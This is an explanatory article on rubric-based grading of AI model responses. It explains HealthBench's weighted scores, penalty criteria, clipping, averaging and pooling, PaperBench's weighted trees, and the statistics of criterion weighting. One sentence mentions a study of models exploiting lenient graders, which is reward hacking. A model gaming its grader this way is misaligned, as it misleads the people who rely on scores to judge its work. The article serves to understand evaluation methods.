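# Rubric-based grading of model responses: how point weights and met/not-met verdicts determine benchmark scores

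## What are criteria, point weights, verdicts and meta-evaluations?

Rubric-based grading scores free-text answers from AI models. For each question, experts write criteria describing what a good answer should contain and which faults it should avoid, and they assign points to each criterion. A grader, now usually another AI model, marks each criterion met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing models, average these scores over hundreds or thousands of questions. The best-known example is HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI released in May 2025. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call it the most widely used health benchmark and cite its appearance in 2026 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

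### Marking without an answer key

Medical tests for AI models were long multiple-choice exams, in which a program compares the model's answers with a key and the result is not in dispute. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, a paper about a family of open medical language models, acknowledges this advantage but argues that a model's odds of producing the right letter are poor evidence of how it handles free text, such as summarising a document. Models that excel in exams have also struggled to gather the right information from a patient or to follow clinical guidelines, according to *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study set in Kenya.

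In an open-ended question, a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes might write that her doctor wants to start her on insulin, that she is afraid of needles and worried about low blood sugar, and ask what she should know. Two excellent replies might have hardly a sentence in common, so a program that compared each with a stored reference answer would mostly measure wording. A reply can also be right on nine points and dangerous on a tenth, and a single right-or-wrong mark would not show this.

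A single "ground truth" is hard to define for school essays because they mix open-ended creativity with strict rules of language, according to *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026). In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) call tasks like these non-verifiable because no program can check exactly whether an answer succeeded.

### One overall mark or many small ones

Teachers can mark such work in two ways. In holistic grading, the marker considers the work as a whole and gives it one overall mark. In analytic grading, the marker marks each criterion separately. According to the education research summarized by Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, holistic grading is faster but less informative.

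Rao and Callison-Burch, whose grading software uses analytic rubrics by default, add that marking each criterion separately makes it harder for one quality to affect the mark for another, as when smooth prose earns credit for accuracy. It also lets researchers measure how well graders agree on each criterion, and it shows developers which criteria a model fails. However, an analytic rubric with a total score requires someone to choose a number for how much each criterion is worth, and that number can be wrong. A holistic marker makes the same judgment without writing it down.

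Many AI researchers use rubrics in which every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes these rubrics as "atomic" and classifies HealthBench as one of them. A strict educator might call them checklists instead, because in schools and universities a rubric normally describes several levels of quality for each criterion, often four or five. In work on AI models, a rubric is the list of criteria against which a grader marks one response, and a criterion is one checkable statement about that response.

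### One question from start to finish

The diabetes question comes from the worked example in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source port of the benchmark. The example appears to be invented for teaching, since some of its criteria carry labels that HealthBench does not use, but it follows the real steps. An expert first writes criteria for this conversation, six in this case, and gives each a point weight, the number of points it adds to or subtracts from the score when the response meets it.

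The model under test then explains that doctors often turn to insulin when tablets no longer control blood sugar. It advises the woman to check her levels before meals and at bedtime, watch for signs of low blood sugar, and carry glucose. It mentions the very fine needles of modern insulin pens and ends by urging her to follow her doctor's dosing instructions. The grader, which can be a person or a model, compares this reply with one criterion at a time. Its judgment on each criterion, met or not met, is called a verdict.

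| Criterion | Point weight | Verdict | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why a doctor would prescribe insulin | +5 | met | +5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | +7 | met | +7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | met | +6 |
| Refers her to a professional for dosing | +4 | met | +4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | not met | 0 |
| Explains things in overly complex terms | −2 | not met | 0 |

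The response earns 22 points. Its weighted score is the points earned divided by the sum of the positive weights. That sum is also 22, so the score is 1, the maximum.

The last two rows are penalty criteria. A penalty criterion describes a fault and has negative points. It is met when the response has the fault, so "not met" is the good outcome. This is easy to get backwards, so OpenAI's grading prompt, which Flathers and colleagues reprint, includes examples. If the criterion reads "Is overly verbose" and the response is concise, the correct verdict is not met. Under the prompt's rules, a response meets a criterion with several parts only if it satisfies all of them. However, anything after "such as" or "including" is only an example, and the response may offer a different one.

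A penalty applies in one case from *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who work for the maker of a medical assistant, graded its reply to a clinician treating a haemophilia patient who was bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure kept falling despite treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician, within the first sentence or two, to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for recommending clotting factor with a specific dose. It deducts 10 if the response fails to direct the clinician to emergency help. The assistant earned 7 points for mentioning fluids, but it gave no dose and never said to call anyone. Omitting the call for help both forfeited 10 points and triggered the 10-point deduction, so the reply scored −3 out of a possible 25.

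A weighted score is one way to combine verdicts. If the answer about insulin had ignored the needles, its weighted score would drop to 16 out of 22. Its unweighted pass rate, the share of criteria satisfied, would be five out of six, because a response satisfies a penalty criterion by avoiding the fault. An all-pass score is stricter. It is 1 if the response meets every required criterion and 0 otherwise, so this answer would score 0 if the needles criterion were required.

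Designers can also make a criterion a gate, so that failing it sets the score to zero or caps it, whatever else the response gets right. Made-up clinical information would be a natural candidate. HealthBench uses the weighted score. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, counts all 30 criteria for a case equally and leaves weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

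### What HealthBench contains

Zheng and colleagues also give HealthBench's dimensions for comparison with their own. OpenAI had 262 physicians write rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. Each conversation, whether one message or several, ends with the user's turn, and the model being tested writes the reply.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts part of the benchmark for Japan, describes each criterion as having a text, a nonzero point weight and a label for one of five qualities. By Inspect Evals' figures, 39% of the criteria assess completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% context awareness, 8% communication quality and 4% instruction following. A thorough response therefore has many chances to earn points.

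OpenAI sorted the conversations into seven themes. The two largest, adapting advice to health care in different parts of the world and answering under uncertainty, have more than a thousand conversations each. Emergencies make up 482. The conversations span 26 clinical specialties. Although the physicians came from 60 countries, Liu and Liu (2025) found in *Dissecting HealthBench* that 85% of the conversations are in English. Most of the conversations are synthetic, which Liu and Liu count as a limitation because real patients switch topics, phrase things oddly and bring up unexpected worries.

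Point weights run from −10 to +10. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used the rubrics in *Does the Citation Matter?* to grade the AI summaries that appear with Google's search results. One criterion they cite adds 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Another subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. About 30% of the 41,180 criteria in their sample were penalty criteria, and each rubric had between 2 and 48 criteria.

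Physicians wrote 85% of the criteria in that sample, each for a single conversation. The other 15% were copies of 34 consensus criteria that OpenAI shared across many conversations, such as one about referring the user to emergency care.

### Scores for models, verdicts for checking the grader

OpenAI's standard grader is GPT-4.1, one of its own models. It grades each criterion in a separate request, so one response typically takes ten or more requests. Testing a model takes 48,562 verdicts, more than any panel of physicians would take on. The drawback is that the tested model's score also depends on GPT-4.1's verdicts.

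Inspect Evals' port uses a different grader, GPT-4o-mini, and its maintainers tried to reproduce two of OpenAI's published results on the full benchmark. GPT-4o scored 0.32, the same as in OpenAI's results. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model, scored 0.22, while OpenAI had reported 0.16. Two models are too few to tell how much of that gap comes from the grader, but the gap is a good reason to ask how good the grader is.

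A meta-evaluation tests the grader by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts on the same responses. Inspect Evals again uses the diabetes conversation as an example. The criterion is that the response explains how insulin works in the body, and the response says that insulin allows cells to absorb glucose. The grader marks the criterion as met. Three of four physicians did too, so the grader's verdict counts as correct.

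HealthBench produces weighted scores for comparing models. It also has a separate file of 60,896 physician verdicts for checking graders, which doesn't involve points. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes each entry in the file as a criterion, a conversation, a response and one physician's mark of met or not met. The file covers only the 34 consensus criteria, and 186 of the 262 physicians did the marking.

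Several measures summarize how well a grader agrees with physicians. Taking the physicians' verdicts as correct, sensitivity is the share of met criteria that the grader marks met, and specificity is the share of unmet criteria that it marks not met. OpenAI's main measure is macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for a verdict is high only if the grader gives that verdict in most of the cases where it is correct and seldom gives it in other cases. Averaging the two scores keeps a grader from scoring well by marking nearly everything met.

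None of these measures accounts for a criterion's point weight. In the insulin rubric, if the grader wrongly decides that the answer was too complex, the response loses 2 of its 22 points. If the grader wrongly decides that the answer contained made-up clinical information, the response loses 8. A meta-evaluation would record one wrong verdict in either case. Developers publish the weighted scores, but the case for trusting the grader behind them rests largely on its agreement with physicians on unweighted verdicts, so it matters how much that agreement can establish about a weighted score.

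## How do met and not-met verdicts become a benchmark score?

Testing one model on HealthBench produces tens of thousands of yes-or-no verdicts, which OpenAI reduces to a single score, such as 0.32 for GPT-4o. OpenAI first turns the verdicts on each response into a score for that response, then combines the scores of 5,000 responses into a score for the model.

For a single response, the weighted score is

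s = (sum of w_k × z_k) / (sum of the positive w_k)

Here w_k is the point weight of criterion k, and z_k is the verdict on it, 1 for met and 0 for not met. Any penalty the response triggers lowers the numerator, while the denominator is the same for every response to the question.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the score from the same formula as the reward in reinforcement learning. They point out that a response scores 1 if it meets every positive criterion and triggers no penalty, and that severe faults can push the score below 0.

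### Four responses to one rubric

For example, a rubric might have four positive criteria, worth 10, 5, 3 and 2 points (20 in total), and one penalty criterion worth −8.

| Response | Criteria it meets | Points | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10, +5 | 15 | 0.75 |
| B | +5, +3, +2 | 10 | 0.50 |
| C | all five, including the penalty | 12 | 0.60 |
| D | +3 and the penalty | −5 | −0.25 |

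Response B meets more criteria than Response A but scores lower, because the 10-point criterion is worth as much as the other three positive criteria together. Response C includes everything the expert asked for but also has a serious fault. It still scores higher than Response B, which has no fault but misses the 10-point criterion. A simple sum lets points from met criteria offset a serious fault, which a gate on the fault would prevent.

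Each verdict also moves the score by a fixed amount, whatever the other verdicts are. In this rubric, meeting the 10-point criterion adds 0.50 and triggering the penalty subtracts 0.40. The formula can't account for advice that is useful only alongside other advice, or for a fault that matters less because the response corrects it two sentences later. An expert who wants the score to reflect such cases has to write them into a criterion.

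### Why penalties stay out of the denominator

The denominator is the highest total a response can reach. It excludes penalty criteria, because a response can avoid their deductions but cannot earn points from them.

If penalties counted in the denominator, the top score would depend on how many faults the expert listed. Adding the −8 with its minus sign would shrink the denominator to 12, and a flawless response would score 20/12, or 1.67. Adding it as a positive 8 would raise the denominator to 28, and a flawless response would score only 20/28, or 0.71. When penalties count only in the numerator, a flawless response scores 1 on every rubric.

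Another consistent solution is to give the response credit for each fault it avoids. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study of models trained on rubric scores. Their numerator is the positive points earned plus the size of every avoided penalty, and their denominator is the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the example rubric, the denominator becomes 28. Response A scores 23/28, or 0.82, followed by Response C at 0.71, Response B at 0.64 and Response D at 0.11.

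These scores always fall between 0 and 1, but a blank reply would score 8/28, or 0.29, on the example rubric because it says nothing wrong. Under HealthBench's formula, it would score 0.

If s is a response's HealthBench score, P is the sum of the positive weights, and N is the total size of the penalties, then Mahmoud and colleagues' score equals (P × s + N) / (P + N). Their score is therefore never lower than the HealthBench score, and it ranks responses to the same question in the same order.

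The two formulas can still rank models differently, because the conversion between them depends on how many penalty points each rubric contains. Suppose Model X gives Response A and Model Y gives Response B. On a second rubric, with 20 positive points and no penalties, X earns 10 points and Y earns 14. With the same verdicts and weights, X leads under HealthBench's formula, averaging 0.625 to Y's 0.60, but Y leads under the other formula, 0.67 to 0.66.

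Mahmoud and colleagues measured how models exploit lenient graders using data in which all the weights are positive, so N is zero and the two formulas agree. The formulas disagree on HealthBench, where roughly three in ten criteria are penalties. Readers should therefore check the denominators before comparing HealthBench scores from different papers.

Experts can also give an action extra weight, without changing the denominator, by writing both a reward for doing it and a penalty for omitting it. In the haemophilia case that Ravichandran and colleagues graded, the assistant's reply earned −3 of 25 points, a weighted score of −0.12. If its first sentence had told the clinician to call for help, the reply would have gained 10 points and avoided a 10-point deduction, for a score of 17/25, or 0.68. This one instruction changes the score by 0.80, even though the largest weight in the rubric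 is 10 of 25 points, or 0.40.

### Negative scores and clipping

The maximum score is 1, but the minimum depends on the rubric. In the example rubric, the lowest possible score is −0.40, for a response that triggers the penalty and meets no other criterion. A rubric with one 5-point positive criterion and two 10-point penalties could produce a score of −4.

HealthBench keeps published results between 0 and 1 by clipping, which replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. Only the lower limit has an effect, because no score can exceed 1. Researchers describe this step in two ways that lead to different results.

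Suppose a model gives Response D in one conversation and Response A in another, so its scores are −0.25 and 0.75. If the program averages the scores first, it gets 0.25, which needs no clipping. If it clips each score first, the scores become 0 and 0.75, and their average is 0.375, which is 50% higher.

Ravichandran and colleagues print pseudocode that clips each response's score before averaging. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the score for a conversation go negative, average the scores across conversations, and clip only the average. They attribute this order to the official HealthBench protocol. Inspect Evals, whose port of the benchmark reproduced OpenAI's score for GPT-4o, gives the same rule.

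HealthBench Professional, the benchmark's offshoot for clinicians, follows the same order. It has 525 cases based on clinicians' queries. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index that combines several medical benchmarks, graded eight responses per case for each model, adjusted the 4,200 scores for length, averaged them, and clipped only the mean. These accounts, one of which describes a working port of the code, establish that clipping applies to the final mean, with the pseudocode that clips each response as the exception.

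Clipping each response's score at zero can raise a model's result but never lower it. If the plain average is not negative, the increase equals the total amount by which scores fall below zero, divided by the number of conversations. In the two-conversation example, that is 0.25 divided by 2, or 0.125. The increase is almost zero for a strong model with few negative scores, but it can be large for a weak model on difficult questions.

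This matters for HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations chosen because leading models did badly on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, has a published score of 0.02. Since HealthBench clips the final mean, many of that model's answers may have earned a fair number of points that were cancelled out by negative scores on other answers. If HealthBench instead clipped each answer's score before averaging, 0.02 would mean that hardly any answer earned anything.

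It also complicates a comparison by Ravichandran and colleagues, who report 0.68 on HealthBench Hard for their company's assistant, against a published 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If they clipped each response as their pseudocode does, their assistant was scored under a more lenient rule than GPT-5. The assistant would probably still lead under the same rule, though by an uncertain margin, because clipping alone is unlikely to account for the whole gap of 0.22. That would require negative scores equivalent to one reply in five at around −1, which is unlikely with such a high average.

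Both rules are defensible. When a program clips each response's score, further faults have no effect once the score reaches zero. Response D could contain a second dangerous error and still score 0, the same as a blank reply. Clipping only the mean counts those faults, but it also exposes the average to extreme scores from rubrics with few positive points. A single score of −4 would cancel out four perfect scores, and it would be that low partly because the expert happened to write few criteria that could earn credit.

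### From conversations to a benchmark score

HealthBench takes the plain average of the conversation scores, so every conversation counts the same. The value of a point therefore varies between rubrics. A 5-point criterion is worth a quarter of the conversation's score in a rubric with 20 positive points, but a twentieth in a rubric with 100. HealthBench's rubrics range from 2 to 48 criteria, so differences this large are quite possible. If a rubric has only one positive criterion, the verdict on it alone sets the score to 0 or 1, whether the criterion is worth 1 point or 10.

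The alternative is pooling, which divides the total points earned across all conversations by the total positive points available. In the first conversation, Models X and Y again give Response A and Response B, but the second conversation now has a long rubric with 100 positive points.

| Model | Points out of 20 | Points out of 100 | Average of the two scores | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
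| X | 15 | 40 | 0.575 | 0.46 |
| Y | 10 | 60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

X has the higher average score, but Y is clearly ahead on the pooled score because pooling gives the long rubric five times the influence of the short one.

The best argument for averaging conversation scores is that 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, and they may have had different ideas of what a point is worth. One might give 8 or 9 points to anything useful, while another gives 3 or 4. Doubling every weight in a rubric doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the conversation's score depends only on the ratios between the weights. If points were pooled across conversations, the generous physician's conversations would count for more just because the weights were larger.

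Averaging rubric scores gives important criteria less weight in rubrics with many points. If telling a patient to go to hospital is worth 10 points, it decides half of the score in a 20-point rubric but only a tenth in a 100-point rubric, although the patient's need may be just as urgent. Pooling points across rubrics would give those 10 points the same value everywhere, but this would be an improvement only if physicians had assigned points on a common scale.

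*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also averages scores across tasks. It tests AI agents that search the web and write reports on practical questions, using 203 tasks and 4,014 criteria with weights between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. Each task counts equally in the average, regardless of how many criteria it has or how large their weights are. There are no penalty criteria, so scores cannot be negative and do not need clipping.

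The same effect appears when an index averages whole benchmarks. *InclusionMed* gives each of its five benchmarks 20% of the total. One of them has 22 cases and HealthBench Professional has 525, so each case in the smaller benchmark affects a model's overall result about 24 times as much as a case in HealthBench Professional.

HealthBench can also break a score down by category, such as accuracy or communication. In the worked example from Inspect Evals, the formula stays the same but covers only the criteria labeled with that category. This makes the denominators smaller and the scores more volatile. In the insulin rubric, the accuracy category contains one positive criterion worth 5 points and the 8-point penalty for made-up clinical information. If the answer had met all the positive criteria but included made-up clinical information, its overall score would have been 14/22, or 0.64, while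 its accuracy score would have been −3/5, or −0.60. The formula could not score a category that contained only penalties, because there would be no positive points to divide by.

Inspect Evals estimates the uncertainty of the overall average by bootstrapping. The program draws a new set of the same size at random from the benchmark's conversations, allowing repeats, and averages their scores. It does this 1,000 times. The spread of the averages shows how much a model's result depends on which conversations happened to be in the benchmark. Every set reuses the same verdicts, so a grader that is too generous everywhere raises all 1,000 averages, and the margin of error doesn't account for that bias.

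### PaperBench's weighted tree

A flat list works for a health conversation with a dozen criteria, but a larger task may need hundreds. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. For each paper, an agent must write code that reproduces the results when run. The OpenAI team wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors, and the 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria in total.

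Each rubric is a tree. The top level is a broad statement, for example that a paper on reinforcement learning has been reproduced. One branch below it requires the agent to have implemented the necessary methods. That branch narrows to the model's architecture, then to a component called the encoder, and ends in a requirement that the encoder sort an input value into 32 bins. Endpoints like this are called leaves, and the grader marks only these, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

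Each parent's score is then the weighted average of its children's scores, and the score at the top is the result for the paper. There are no penalties, so the result lies between 0 and 1. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the results for the 20 papers.

People set each item's weight by comparing it only with its siblings, the other items under the same parent. A leaf's share of the paper's score is its weight divided by the combined weight of all items under its parent, multiplied by the same fraction for each branch above it. Suppose a main branch has 3 of the 6 points in its group, a smaller branch inside it has 2 of 8, and a leaf inside that has 1 of 5. The leaf's share of the paper's score is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/40, or 2.5%. With 20 papers, the leaf accounts for 0.125% of the benchmark score, roughly ten times the 0.012% or so it would have if all 8,316 leaves counted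 equally.

In a tree, an expert can divide a branch into any number of leaves without changing the branch's share of the total. In a flat list, an expert who splits a 6-point criterion into three 6-point criteria makes that topic count three times as much.

PaperBench's rubrics differ greatly in size, but each paper counts for 5% of the benchmark score. The largest rubric, for a paper on training neural networks to solve physics equations, has 1,963 leaves, almost a quarter of all the leaves in the benchmark. The smallest has 69, so on average each of its leaves counts 28 times as much as one in the largest. In the largest rubric, 1,815 leaves check whether the agent's code carried out a particular run, and only 22 check whether the results match the paper's. In a flat list with equal weights, those 22 leaves would make up about 1% of the paper's score, but a tree lets the designers give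 them more weight.

The drawback is that a leaf's weight is a poor guide to its importance. A leaf with weight 10 deep inside a minor branch can count for less than one with weight 1 near the top. An expert can choose sensible weights within every group of siblings and still produce shares of the total that nobody intended, so designers would do well to calculate and check the final shares.

The final score can also make an agent's work look more successful than it was. In 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score with the standard setup, 21.0%. Starace and colleagues also scored each type of leaf separately, and the agent got 35.4% for writing the right code, 1.8% for running it successfully and 0.7% for matching the papers' results. The designers had included leaves for code and for successful runs to give agents credit for partial progress. Most of the 21% was this partial credit, and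 the agent had replicated almost none of the published findings.

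## How much do the weights change the ranking of responses and models?

HealthBench's physicians assigned points to each of 48,562 criteria. These weights matter little for comparisons if counting every criterion equally would put responses and models in nearly the same order. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1930s, mostly for exams and aptitude tests. Their results give a rough prediction of how much weighting changes a ranking, based on the weights and how closely the criteria are related.

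### The correlation between two totals

Take a rubric with four criteria worth 10, 5, 3 and 2 points. Suppose that the verdicts are uncorrelated across many responses, so meeting one criterion says nothing about meeting another, and that each verdict has the same variance, σ². The weighted total W is the sum of w_k × z_k, and the unweighted total U is the number of criteria met. With K criteria:

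variance of W = σ² × (sum of w_k²)

variance of U = σ² × K

covariance of W and U = σ² × (sum of w_k)

The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. The σ² cancels, which leaves

r = (sum of w_k) / √(K × sum of w_k²) = mean(w) / rms(w)

The root mean square (rms) is the square root of the average squared weight. Here the mean is 5 and the rms is √34.5, or 5.87, so r is 0.85.

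Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, expresses the same result as r² = 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The correlation r therefore depends only on the relative spread of the weights. Ten criteria worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points give a correlation of 0.89. If the weights are spread evenly over any range without negative values, the correlation cannot fall below about 0.87. A lower correlation requires a lopsided rubric, such as one with one 10-point criterion and nine 1-point criteria, which gives 0.58.

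The same formula works for penalty criteria if the weight is the size of the penalty, because avoiding an 8-point deduction is worth 8 points and counts as one satisfied criterion in the pass rate. Adding an 8-point penalty to the four criteria above gives 0.88.

Real criteria are rarely uncorrelated, since a response that is good in one way tends to be good in others. If every pair of criteria has correlation ρ, the covariance and the variance of U are both multiplied by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, and the variance of W becomes

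σ² × [(1 − ρ) × (sum of w_k²) + ρ × (sum of w_k)²]

For ρ = 0.3, the covariance is 38σ², the variance of U is 7.6σ² and the variance of W is 216.6σ², so the correlation between the totals is 38/√(7.6 × 216.6), or 0.94. When the criteria partly measure the same thing, it matters less which of them gets the extra points.

Longer rubrics strengthen this effect. The median HealthBench rubric has 11 criteria. At that length, with the same relative spread of weights and the same ρ, the correlation rises to 0.97. But if the criteria are uncorrelated, it stays at 0.85 regardless of how many there are.

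### What exam research found

The classic source is Wilks (1938), *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*, which considers the case where there is no outcome to fit the weights to. Rubric writers are usually in the same position. Wainer (1976) summarizes the theorem in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*. With enough positively correlated variables, almost any set of weights gives the same prediction. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) applies the theorem to decisions such as hiring and concludes that weights usually make little difference to the order of candidates.

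Wainer's own theorem is about predicting an outcome. If the best coefficients for standardized, uncorrelated variables are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, replacing them all with 0.5 reduces the accuracy of the prediction only slightly. Wainer put the expected loss at 1/96 of the outcome's variance per variable, but the correct average is 1/48. Rozeboom showed that these assumptions can hold for at most three variables, because four would explain more than 100% of the outcome's variance.

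In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) tried to predict how faculty would later rate 111 psychology graduate students from their test scores, their college grades and the selectivity of their colleges. Weighting the three measures equally gave a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. Statistically fitted weights, checked on students not used to fit them, gave 0.38. The admissions committee's own judgments had a correlation of 0.19, although that figure covers only 23 students.

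Dawes concluded that experts are much better at choosing what information to look at than at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated overall severity. The severity ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a statistical model using the doctors' coded features did. This suggests that physicians contribute more to a rubric by writing the criteria than by setting the points.

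The argument for equal weights applies only partly to weights set by physicians. Fitted weights often do worse than equal weights because they fit noise in a small sample, but a physician's weights aren't estimated from a sample. A physician's weights may also express a value judgment, for example that failing to send someone to hospital is worse than five lapses in tone, and no outcome data could refute that.

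Rozeboom also warned that the average correlation between criteria can be misleading. Suppose a rubric has five criteria on medical content worth 8 points each and five on style worth 2 each. The criteria within each group correlate at 0.5, but content and style are unrelated. The average correlation across all pairs is 0.22, and Rozeboom's general formula uses that average to predict a correlation of 0.96 between the weighted and unweighted totals. The actual correlation is 0.86, because the weights favor one whole group over the other. It would be even lower if thorough responses tended to have worse style.

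*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives evidence that the scoring rule matters most when criteria disagree. It compares rubric points with scoring based on item response theory, a set of statistical models from exam research that estimate how well each item separates strong answers from weak ones. The researchers randomly split each rubric in half and ranked the same responses with each half. On all four datasets, the two rankings agreed better with item-response scoring than with rubric points. The advantage was 14 points of rank correlation for the prompts where the two halves had agreed least, and 1 point where they had agreed most.

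### From correlations to rankings

Two responses can still change places in the ranking when the correlation is 0.85. With only four criteria, we can count every case. Each response has 16 possible sets of verdicts, so two responses have 256 combinations, all equally likely if each response has an even chance of meeting each criterion.

| Result for weights 10, 5, 3 and 2 | Combinations | Share |
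|---|---|---|
| Both totals favor the same response | 168 | 66% |
| Equal counting ties, weights decide | 54 | 21% |
| The totals favor opposite responses | 12 | 5% |
| Weights tie, equal counting decides | 6 | 2% |
| Both responses meet the same criteria | 16 | 6% |

In a rubric this short, weights mostly break ties. They reverse the order in only one case in twenty, such as when one response meets the 10-point criterion and the other meets the 5-point and 3-point criteria.

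Longer rubrics produce fewer ties and more reversals, in which the weighted and unweighted totals rank two responses in opposite order. If both totals roughly follow a bell curve and their correlation is r, the share of pairs that reverse is arccos(r)/π. This is 18% for a correlation of 0.85, 11% for 0.94 and 8% for 0.97.

So far we have assumed that every criterion has the same variance, which is unrealistic. If a share p of responses meets a criterion, the average verdict is p. Each verdict is 0 or 1 and so equals its own square, which means the average squared verdict is also p. The variance is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p). It is largest, at 0.25, when half of the responses meet the criterion, and zero when all or none do.

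A criterion that every response meets cannot affect the ranking, whatever its weight, because it adds the same number of points to every total. The same is true of a penalty that no response triggers.

Criteria that nearly every response meets have little effect on most comparisons. A criterion's contribution to the spread of total scores is its weight times its standard deviation, or w × √(p(1 − p)), where w is the weight and p is the share of responses that meet the criterion. This is 1.4 for a 10-point criterion that 98% of responses meet and 1.5 for a 3-point criterion that half meet, so the 3-point criterion does slightly more to separate the responses. A response that misses the 10-point criterion still loses 10 points, which is presumably what the expert intended.

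As models improve, the less important criteria decide the ranking if the most heavily weighted ones cover basics that every strong model gets right. In the example, once every response meets the 10-point criterion, only the criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points still affect the ranking, and the correlation between the weighted score and a score that counts all criteria equally rises from 0.85 to 0.94.

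### Weights from pairwise comparisons

The theory describes how closely two totals agree, but finding out which one is better requires an outside judgment of the responses. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) used six sets of paired responses, with a label for the better response in each pair. They changed the weights while keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed, and measured how often the response labeled better got the higher score, counting a tie as half.

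Yang and colleagues' method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, gets its weights from another language model, GPT-4.1. It asks the model which of two criteria should count for more, or whether neither should, and repeats this for every pair. This way the model doesn't have to consider the whole rubric at once and invent numbers. The method presents each pair in both orders, since the model's answer can depend on which criterion comes first. If the model picks the same criterion both times, the method records a fixed ratio in that criterion's favor, say 3 to 1. Otherwise it records 1 to 1.

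These ratios form a table in which a_ij compares criterion i with criterion j. Ideally, each a_ij would equal w_i/w_j. The method takes the weights from the table's principal eigenvector, the set of positive weights that satisfies

(sum over j of a_ij × w_j) = λ × w_i

for every criterion i, where λ is the table's largest eigenvalue. A criterion gets a large weight if it beats other criteria, and beating one that itself has a large weight helps more.

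With a ratio of 3, if one criterion ranks above two others that tie, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the first ranks above the second and third, and the second ranks above the third, the weights are 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14.

The answers can also contradict each other. If A outweighs B, B outweighs C and C outweighs A, no weights can reproduce all three answers. For K criteria, λ equals K when the ratios are fully consistent and exceeds K otherwise. If the excess is too large compared with that of random tables, the model reviews every pair again, this time seeing its earlier answers and reasons. The new table is kept only if it is more consistent.

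One of the paper's examples shows why weights might help. A user asks for the capital of France. One response answers Paris, while the other gives the wrong city but includes a heading and a friendly closing. If the rubric has one equally weighted criterion each for the correct answer, the heading and the closing, the correct response scores 1/3 and the wrong one 2/3. Weighting the correct answer 0.6 and the other two criteria 0.2 each changes the scores to 0.6 and 0.4. But at the same 3 to 1 ratio, a wrong response that met four minor criteria would still score higher than a correct one that met none of them, by 4/7 to 3/7.

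The table gives accuracy on the six sets. The "overlap discount" is an earlier method that gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to match, regardless of how important those criteria are.

| Test set | Equal weights | Weights assigned directly | Overlap discount | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.780 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
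| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| RM-Chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| Chat-Hard | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| Precise-IF | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.744 | 0.762 |

Weights derived from pairwise comparisons gave the highest accuracy on every set, 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points above equal weights. Weights that GPT-4.1 assigned directly gained only 0.2 points on average and did worse than equal weights on RM-Chat and Chat-Hard, so unequal weights alone evidently don't guarantee an improvement. Putting all the comparisons into a single request for each display order lowered accuracy on JudgeBench from 0.783 to 0.758, slightly below equal weights.

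The largest gain was on Precise-IF, which tests whether responses follow exact instructions. That makes sense because the prompt for the comparisons instructs the model to rank anything the user explicitly asked for above general quality. With equal weights, several general criteria can easily outweigh the one instruction that matters.

These gains may be slightly overstated because Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each test set. However, every ratio of 2 or more that they tried beat the overlap discount on average over four of the sets, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best ratio.

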